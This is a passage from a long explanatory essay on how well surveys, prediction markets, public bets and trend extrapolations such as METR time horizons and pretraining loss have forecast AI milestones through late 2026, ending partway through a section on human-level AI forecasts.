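The forecasts that failed worst were made when AI scores were near zero, with the best score at 6.9% on MATH in 2021, 2% on FrontierMath before o3, and one problem in 15 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard). Such low scores give forecasters no trend to extrapolate, and it is hard to tell whether a model that fails nearly every problem is far from solving them or only one improvement away. Forecasters have more to work with after a large jump. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made their good forecasts just after Minerva, and most AI Digest respondents made theirs just after o3.

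This explanation is incomplete. The Hypermind forecasters had a higher starting score to work from on MMLU and six weeks to think about Minerva, and their forecasts still missed. The starting score on Cybench was not close to zero either.

Self-selection is harder to assess. The participants read an AI newsletter and volunteered to forecast benchmark scores, so they probably knew the recent results better than most superforecasters did. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. They also expected human-level AI unusually soon, so they may have done well because they were optimistic and AI advanced quickly that year.

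The evidence for that suspicion is weak. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. Three named staff members of the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very rapid progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and lost points by expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

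Expertise alone doesn't explain the result, since LEAP's members are on average far more senior. That panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may not follow benchmark scores closely, but Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its computer scientists and its other experts. Following the news from week to week may help more with these questions than a distinguished career does.

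Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar ranking from a wider set of forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might come by 2030, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

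Luck may also have contributed to the AI Digest result, because the survey covered only five benchmarks in one year, and their scores tend to rise together when a new kind of model comes out. The best way to find out whether the people or the timing made the difference would be to ask newsletter readers, superforecasters and senior experts the same questions in the same month, but nobody has done this. AI Digest's second survey, run with the AI Futures Project, closed on 25 January 2026 and covers scores up to the end of 2026, so its results should be available early in 2027.

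## Prediction markets, crowd forecasts and public bets

Surveys and panels collect forecasts at set times, but people can update their forecasts on a forecasting site or prediction market on any day. These sites and markets therefore often show what people expected just before an AI result. Most forecasters were still far too cautious about AI in mathematics, though they were too optimistic about it on Angry Birds.

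### How the number comes about

Metaculus users forecast without staking money. Each user enters a probability or, if the question asks for a date, a probability distribution over possible dates. The site's headline figure is the median of these forecasts, with newer ones counting for more. Alexander explains that Metaculus also calculates a version that gives more weight to people who have been right before.

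In a prediction market, people trade contracts. The usual kind pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price corresponds to a probability, according to Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026). Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to make 20 cents on a contract that costs 40 cents. Buyers who think this push the price up until they no longer expect a profit. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money called mana.

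Crowd forecasts and prediction markets both depend on people staying active. A Metaculus user who predicted 2045 a few years ago and never came back can still shift the median to a later date. A market price also becomes outdated if nobody trades.

Many markets on AI milestones are very small. Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trades in the third quarter of 2026 (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). But its contract on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, had attracted only $88,019 by about April 2025. In a market that size, one person with a modest sum can set the price, and a professional trader has little to gain from correcting it.

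Another problem is that bets on distant events tie up money for years. Suppose a trader thinks an event is 60% likely by 2035 and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth about 70 cents to her now, so she would pay at most 42 cents for a "yes" contract and 28 cents for a "no" contract. A "no" costs 28 cents when a "yes" costs 72, so she has no reason to trade while the "yes" price is between 42 and 72 cents. Exchanges can narrow this range by paying interest on open bets or lending against them.

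### Angry Birds and programming contests

The 60% chance that Metaculus users gave the machines in the 2017 Angry Birds match came from 70 people. Their combined forecast earned a baseline score of −42.6, on a scale where always answering 50% earns zero. That score covers the whole time the question was open and corresponds to an average forecast of about 63%. The combined forecast still did better than the typical participant, scoring 21.4 on a second scale where the average participant scores zero.

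A later question was when an AI would play Angry Birds better than the best people. In autumn 2025 the crowd's median forecast was 31 January 2026, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024). The date passed without a public demonstration. Nobody seems to have been preparing a match that would explain a median only a few months away, so many of the forecasts were probably made years earlier, when 2026 seemed far off.

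The same page gave a forecast of July 2029 for an AI winning the puzzle game Portal 2 on its first run, based on just 18 forecasters. On Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer*, traders in April 2026 gave a 47% chance that AI would play unfamiliar games about as well as an unpractised amateur by 2028. The question is close to the survey milestone about random games.

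The crowd did better on programming. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) asked about the informatics olympiad. The last median forecast was 28 November 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025, almost ten months earlier. There was no olympiad that February, so the site must have accepted a result on problems from an earlier year. An AI first reached gold level at a live contest in August 2025, about three months before the median forecast.

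In March 2025, 139 forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) expected 2027 to be the year AI could solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on the first try. The middle half of the forecast ran from 2025 to 2029. By September 2026, an openly available model had averaged 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro with single attempts. This suggests that 2027 was a good forecast and perhaps slightly late, although the Metaculus question may require a particular set of problems.

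### The Olympiad bet

The best-known public bet on an AI milestone was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected AI's power to grow fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought it could go from modest to overwhelming in a very short time, a change both men call a hard takeoff. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement they could test soon, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

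Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of those years. He thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the students' time limit. Christiano later added details on Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only complete solutions in ordinary language or formal code would count. A company could mark its own AI's work if the marking looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

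Neither man staked money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Somebody who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, which Christiano had given a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky should rise by only about a tenth. One commenter thought doubling was far too strong, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

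In 2022 one trader pushed the Manifold price from 58% to 40%, called that a steal, and complained that the bet would lock up his mana. The price was above 80% early in 2025 but only 45% on 12 July, a week before the announcements. It jumped to 93% when OpenAI announced its result, and the market resolved "yes" after Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

He had been right about the hardest problem, though, because neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved problem six. In the 2022 discussion, a former olympiad medallist had pointed out that a specialised program might score 35 in a favourable year while still far from able to solve it. The 2025 winners did score 35, but they were general language models.

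### What the bet could show about sudden progress

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a win would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people put into a problem than on the slow, smooth improvement of machine learning, and would mean that his ranges were too narrow.

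He also said that few people had worked on theorem proving, so a jump there would be little evidence of whether progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. There was hardly any trend to extrapolate, either. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less.

Yudkowsky did not publish a matching list. He stressed that he had first suggested other events he thought likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ended the world. Those events would have tested the disagreement about takeoff more directly but could take decades to settle.

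The medal turned out to be weak evidence for either side. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or won it more convincingly. The score had also risen only from 28 to 35 in a year, and two companies reached 35 at the same time. That looks more like steady progress than a leap, although the switch from specialised systems to general ones was a surprise.

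Christiano, who gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance, had at first thought it completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within days by looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He thinks he overestimated the difficulty because he had competed in the contest and knew it well, and that a wish to stay consistent then kept his estimate low. But he also says that progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he attributes most of the miss to that progress.

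### One medal, several verdicts

Some people who bet on AI at the same Olympiad under different rules lost, even though AI had reached the gold standard. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved "no" on 29 July 2025 because both models that reached it were experimental and unavailable to the public.

On Polymarket, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on whether an AI would win gold by the end of the year. The rules named two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, as the sources for the result. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent in late trades. Traders were almost certain of a "no", presumably because neither body had declared a winner, even though most newspaper readers would have said that an AI had won gold.

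The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required the AI to be open-source, and its median forecast was still 15 August 2026 after the July 2025 results. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 cash bet on similar terms but without this condition. The difference mattered because neither of the models that reached gold in July 2025 was open-source.

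Even in the market on Christiano's bet, traders were partly predicting how the two bettors would interpret its terms. Early in 2025, Manifold traders argued over whether a new model's gold on the 2024 problems would count. One trader thought it would, at least in spirit, and another bet 10,000 mana on "no" during the argument. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

A crowd's probabilities can also be inconsistent. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave separate probabilities for 2025, 2026, 2027, and 2028 or later that added up to 109%.

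### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2025, a year before the proof, the median Metaculus forecast for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved was December 2059. The median forecast for the next solution to any Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031, with a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. The two dates are consistent, since the first of the six problems should be solved well before most of the others. Only 21 people had forecast the Riemann date, and 61 had forecast the date of the next solution.

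By July 2026 the forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s, and just before the proof it was around 2035, as Mowshowitz reports. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though still well after 2026. They had good reason to move their dates earlier after OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes in September, but they could not have known that Levent Alpöge and Claude were making rapid progress in private.

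Claude did no better as a forecaster. When someone asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was to ignore the fact that someone had asked, since people rarely ask whether a 160-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless they have heard something.

The forecast that looks best in hindsight came from one of the smallest markets. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had "no proof" at 75%, a proof by people and AI together at 20%, AI alone at 3% and people alone at 1.7%. Favoring a joint proof over the other two kinds matched what happened well. However, only 16 people had traded, so a single small bet could have produced the 20%. The market could still resolve "no proof", because it requires publication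 in a prestigious journal.

Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 5% in December 2025. The correct answer was "no" because Anthropic found the first proof, so a trader who bet "no" because they thought AI was too weak was right despite underestimating AI.

### P versus NP after the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof moved a real-money market on P versus NP much more. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noticed that the price of a contract for a solution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in about a week. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture, came out that week and probably contributed. On 25 November 2026, the price was still above 50%, and the contract for a solution before 2027 was at 16%.

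Mowshowitz calls the jump from 5% to 50% an overreaction, though he thinks 5% had been too low. The size of the jump supports him. Going from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds is justified only if the week's news was 19 times as likely in a world where somebody settles P versus NP before 2028 as in a world where nobody does. The Riemann proof can't be that informative, because AI could easily be good enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be stuck on P versus NP for years. If the right starting price was 15%, the news would need to be only about six times as likely, which is less far-fetched. Some of the jump may therefore have corrected an old price that few people had been watching.

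The two prices are also hard to reconcile. If the chance of a solution were the same every day and came to 50% by the end of 2027, the chance by the end of 2026 would be only about 6%. Anyone who believed that could have bought "no" at 84 cents and expected a return of about 12% in five weeks, before fees. Mowshowitz thinks 16% is too high for a solution that must also be verified within 37 days. He has no strong view on the price for 2028, but thinks the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low.

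Lance Fortnow, who has studied the problem for decades, is much more sceptical than the traders. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. He had explained why a month earlier in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), arguing that a solution needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. In the same post he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs for him within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. His doubts about known methods deserve more weight than his doubts about AI. Scott Aaronson, who knows the problem just as well, was far more open to an early proof, so expert opinion doesn't settle what the price should be either. A probability well below 50% for a solution before 2028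 seems right, but 5% would now be hard to defend.

### What one miss can show about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking that takes many forecasts, but one surprise can be informative if the forecast was extreme. Suppose events that a crowd calls 2% likely really happen either 2% or 20% of the time. If one of those events happens, the odds in favor of the 20% figure rise tenfold. The 2017 Angry Birds miss is much weaker evidence against the crowd. The crowd gave a human win a 40% chance, so even compared with a rival forecast of 80%, the result only doubles the odds against the crowd's forecast.

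It is fairer to judge a forecast of a date by where the outcome fell in the forecasters' distribution than by the probability they gave to the exact date. Everybody had given a tiny probability to any particular week for the Riemann proof, so that would have been true whenever it came. Gold at the informatics olympiad came about a month before the middle half of the crowd's range began. Navier–Stokes came two years before the middle half began for the next Millennium problem, if that question counts the proof and not the later prize. If a crowd is well calibrated, outcomes should come that early a quarter of the time. Both would come that early one time in 16 if they were independent, but these two have a common cause, which makes the chance higher.

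People also hear more about missed forecasts than about dull successes. An example of a dull success is *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), where 73 Metaculus users gave a median of 1% for a solution by July 2025, and none came.

Bill Gasarch reviews three of his own forecasts for a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and it arrived that October. He counts the last forecast as literally right but really wrong, because he had been thinking of ten to twenty years. Scoring only whether the proof came before the deadline would give him two out of three and hide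 his largest error.

Larger samples suggest that crowds have some skill at forecasting AI, but less than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the crowd with a simple formula that uses only how often similar events have happened before. The crowd beat the formula on both sets, but its advantage was about 70% as large on AI questions as on all questions. This may be because the AI questions were harder.

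According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the crowd's median date for an AI winning Olympiad gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, then 2026. The Riemann forecasts also moved earlier, from 2059 to the 2040s to 2035. If forecasters had taken full account of what they knew, each revision would have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Several consecutive moves to earlier dates suggest that, in mathematics, forecasters reacted too little to each piece of news. The jump on P versus NP may be the first large exception.

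## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task lengths

Some forecasters extend trends instead of collecting opinions. They fit a curve to AI's past scores on a test, or to the lengths of the tasks it has completed, and read off a future value. Anyone can check the calculation, and the method is hard to beat. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a rule that extended current trends was more accurate than the typical participant. But the method fails when a trend changes, and several AI trends have changed speed since 2024.

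### Fitting a curve to a score

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100%. It usually follows something like an S, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Forecasters straighten the S by converting the score p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, 50% has 0 and 80% has 1.39. If a score rises from 20% to 50% in a year, its log-odds rise by 1.39, and another year at the same pace takes it to 80%. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so it should arrive about 1.6 years (2.20/1.39) after the 50% score.

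With few data points, small chance differences in scores greatly affect the forecast, especially when scores are near zero. Suppose the best model solves one of 50 problems one year and ten the next. Extending the line gives a forecast of 75% for the third year. If the first model had happened to solve two problems instead of one, the forecast would be 60%.

A ceiling below 100% also changes the extrapolation. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied that a model could legitimately score only about 84%. With that ceiling, a rise from 20% to 50% extrapolates to 73% a year later instead of 80%, and the score never reaches 90%.

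An extrapolation can fail because the test changes. In the Angry Birds competition, half of the human players beat the best program in 2013, and about an eighth did in 2016. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of those two figures gives 7% for 2017. The organisers made the levels harder that year, and 98% of the human players beat the best program.

New training methods can change the rate of progress across the field at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But an index built from one coding test, WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

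The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that companies sped up one at a time. In this account, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company led the field after its jump. If so, a curve through the industry's best scores combines different companies' progress, and its next bend depends on which company finds the next method.

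Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally*, raises a deeper objection to the log-odds scale. Going from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of outscoring someone on a maths test takes two equal steps in log-odds, but those steps are not equal gains in mathematical ability. This matters more for measuring how much a model has improved than for predicting its score, which only requires that the line stay straight.

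### Three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is good for checking extrapolations because people published several forecasts of its scores before the results came in. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first backtested six methods on 38 language models, using earlier data to predict results that were already known. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score.

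For their real forecast, they used release date to predict Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then used Elo to predict the benchmark score. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and general agents set up with little effort 54%.

The record in February 2026 was 80.9%, so the main forecast was about six points too high. The 54% forecast is harder to check, because companies mostly publish scores from set-ups they have tuned. According to the paper, its method ignored recent gains from giving models more computing time per question, which is a reason to expect its forecasts to be too low. The median forecast from the newsletter readers who volunteered for AI Digest's survey was 88% for almost the same date, so the paper's more elaborate method was about as accurate as their forecast.

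The accuracy of a two-point line would have depended on its starting point, and nobody could have known in May 2025 which starting point was better. The record was 55% at the start of December 2024, 62% at the end of that month and 70% in May 2025. Starting from 62%, the log-odds line gives about 82% for February 2026, very close to the truth. Starting from 55%, it gives about 86%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was further off. It put the score at 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual score was 75%, as a commenter noted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Another commenter read the scenario's steepest curve as predicting that AI would complete four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2025. The best model was still at 1.5 hours in April 2026.

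### How METR measures task length

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores can't rise much further, and forecasters have to start again with a harder test. METR's time horizon is an attempt at a scale with no maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it, with 50% success as the standard: a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model completes half the time.

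METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that METR paid the engineers extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

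Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, with no time limit, and software marks the results. METR fits a curve for each model, where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

α reflects how able the model is, and β how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, which is 2 to the power of α/β.

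A model with α = 0 and β = 0.69 has a one-hour horizon, and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can reliably complete one-hour tasks. When GPT-5 came out, METR estimated its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%.

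METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitting a straight line. A slope of 1.7 doublings a year means one doubling every seven months. Kwa and colleagues found this rate for 2019 to 2025, but noted that it might have increased since 2024.

### The horizons so far

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated older models' time horizons on a larger set of tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last figure is based on a revised set of tasks that METR introduced in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites it from The Information.

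| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
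| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

The estimated doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts. In METR's January 2026 figures, it is 196 days for a line starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Faisal reports about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November update.

This choice greatly affects long-range forecasts. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. That takes 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if each takes four. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, task length would reach a working month in mid-2029 at the slower pace and in late summer 2027 at the faster one.

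Twenty-one months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 8 hours, and one that doubled every four months would reach 38. The faster trend came much closer to a working week of about 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation to month-long tasks within five years now looks slow.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made less accurate forecasts. In January 2026 she expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, and put the middle of her range between 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by March she expected more than 100 hours. In the autumn METR measured a horizon of one working week, which is at the top of her first range and well short of her second forecast. She had already said that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon.

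A forecaster who dates a milestone this way also has to guess how long the job takes a person. If a developer needs a week to build the survey's payment website, AI reaches even odds of success in spring 2028 on the slower trend and in late 2026 on the faster one. Even odds on a typical week-long task is a cautious measure for a job made mostly of standard parts. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had already built very precisely specified projects, such as a web browser and a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

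### What critics say about the tasks

The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR itself pointed out that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set take eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on just five of those. It had doubled the number of long tasks, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR accepts that it must build much longer tasks.

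Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. The November set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR changed its task set in January, the measured time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57% and that of GPT-5 rose 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR said that such changes are natural when updating a pool of tasks without rigid selection rules, and that the new set is better overall.

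In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by about five months, which matters much less than whether the forecast assumes a four-month or a seven-month doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR's more skilled engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time.

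Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps on METR's chart mean equal progress. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark a while ago. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, beyond the longest current tasks.

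The most important criticism is that the original tasks are all software-related jobs that a computer can mark. For other work, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and difficulty for understanding videos. Angry Birds is an extreme case, since a person finishes a level in two or three minutes, but specialised programs failed at such levels for a decade.

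Real work inside AI companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on jobs their staff gave to AI. At 80% success, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam derived those estimates indirectly, from a general capability index, and staff may give AI jobs that depend on knowledge it doesn't have. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Naam finds the gap is growing, which would delay it further.

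In its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR responded by adding tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, though Faisal adds that the best model came out "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year before. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend. The steep software trend is probably the right one to use for milestones like the payment website, which a computer can largely check, but it is a much worse guide to whether AI can choose a theorem worth proving.

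### A trend that changed: pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. Loss isn't capped at 100%, as many benchmark scores are, and it has no marking errors. It also had a reputation for falling smoothly.

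In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right continuation rose 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. Someone who extended the first line in January 2026 would have missed nearly all of that year's improvement.

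The exact multiple is uncertain because only a handful of models came after the break. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, also steepens in 2026, but less clearly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

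Whether to extend the new line depends on why it bent. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then got two years of ordinary research gains at once. If so, the steep stretch is a one-time catch-up, and extending it would be a mistake. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help produce a burst of better training methods as early as 2027, which would keep the line steep. The catch-up explanation fits the flat years before 2026 well, and it would also explain Anthropic's milder bend if Anthropic had less catching up to do. Results from the 2027 models should settle whether the steep stretch was a one-time catch-up.

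Even a good forecast of loss would not give a date for a milestone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage. Techkoll reports that neither of the two capability indexes METR looked at shows a break matching the one in loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

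### Why an open problem has no curve to extend

AI's score on the Navier–Stokes problem went from zero to one on 8 September 2026. Until then, its log-odds were minus infinity, so there was no slope to measure, and the score did not show whether a solution was any closer than in 2016.

Time horizons don't help predict when AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis either, because METR bases a task's length on how long it took people who finished it, and nobody had proved the hypothesis. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture may be one of the few tasks that really are a year long, since most long software projects split into shorter pieces. But the time people have spent on failed attempts doesn't show how long a proof will take. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks.

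Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems between 2000 and the summer of 2026, which gives a base rate of about 4% a year for solving the next one. That rate describes people working without capable AI, and two more problems were then solved within eleven weeks.

The remaining option is to extrapolate scores on a related test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of FrontierMath's hardest problems in March 2026, and a forecaster could have extrapolated from scores like that. She would still have had to guess what score corresponds to solving a Millennium problem, with no earlier case to go by. Counting the problems AI has solved from a long list, such as the thousand or more that Erdős left open, would give a usable curve for forecasting how many it will solve by a given date. The curve would be little help in predicting when AI will solve any particular problem, because the easy ones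 tend to be solved first.

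## Milestone forecasts compared with forecasts of human-level AI

Human-level AI has to cover everything people can do, so forecasts of it should give later dates than forecasts of any single task it includes. In surveys of AI researchers, they don't always do so. Groups of forecasters also disagree by about twenty years on when human-level AI will arrive, and their records on milestones don't show which group is right.

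### Why human-level AI can't come before any of its tasks

Suppose human-level AI means that machines can do every task on a long list. If that has happened by 2040, each task on the list has also become possible by 2040. The chance of human-level AI by any date is therefore no higher than the chance for the least likely task:

P(every task by year t) ≤ the lowest P(single task by year t)

If there is a 30% chance that robots can wire a house by 2040, there is at most a 30% chance of human-level AI by then, however good AI is at mathematics. So the date by which human-level AI is 50% likely can't be earlier than the equivalent date for any task on the list.

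The survey teams average people's curves, which preserves this order. If each person's curve for human-level AI lies on or below all of that person's task curves, the averaged curve for human-level AI lies on or below all the averaged task curves. If respondents disagree about which task is hardest, that average is even lower, as in this example with two respondents.

| Chance by 2040 | Ana | Ben | Average |
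|---|---|---|---|
| Wire a house | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Prove publishable theorems | 30% | 50% | 40% |
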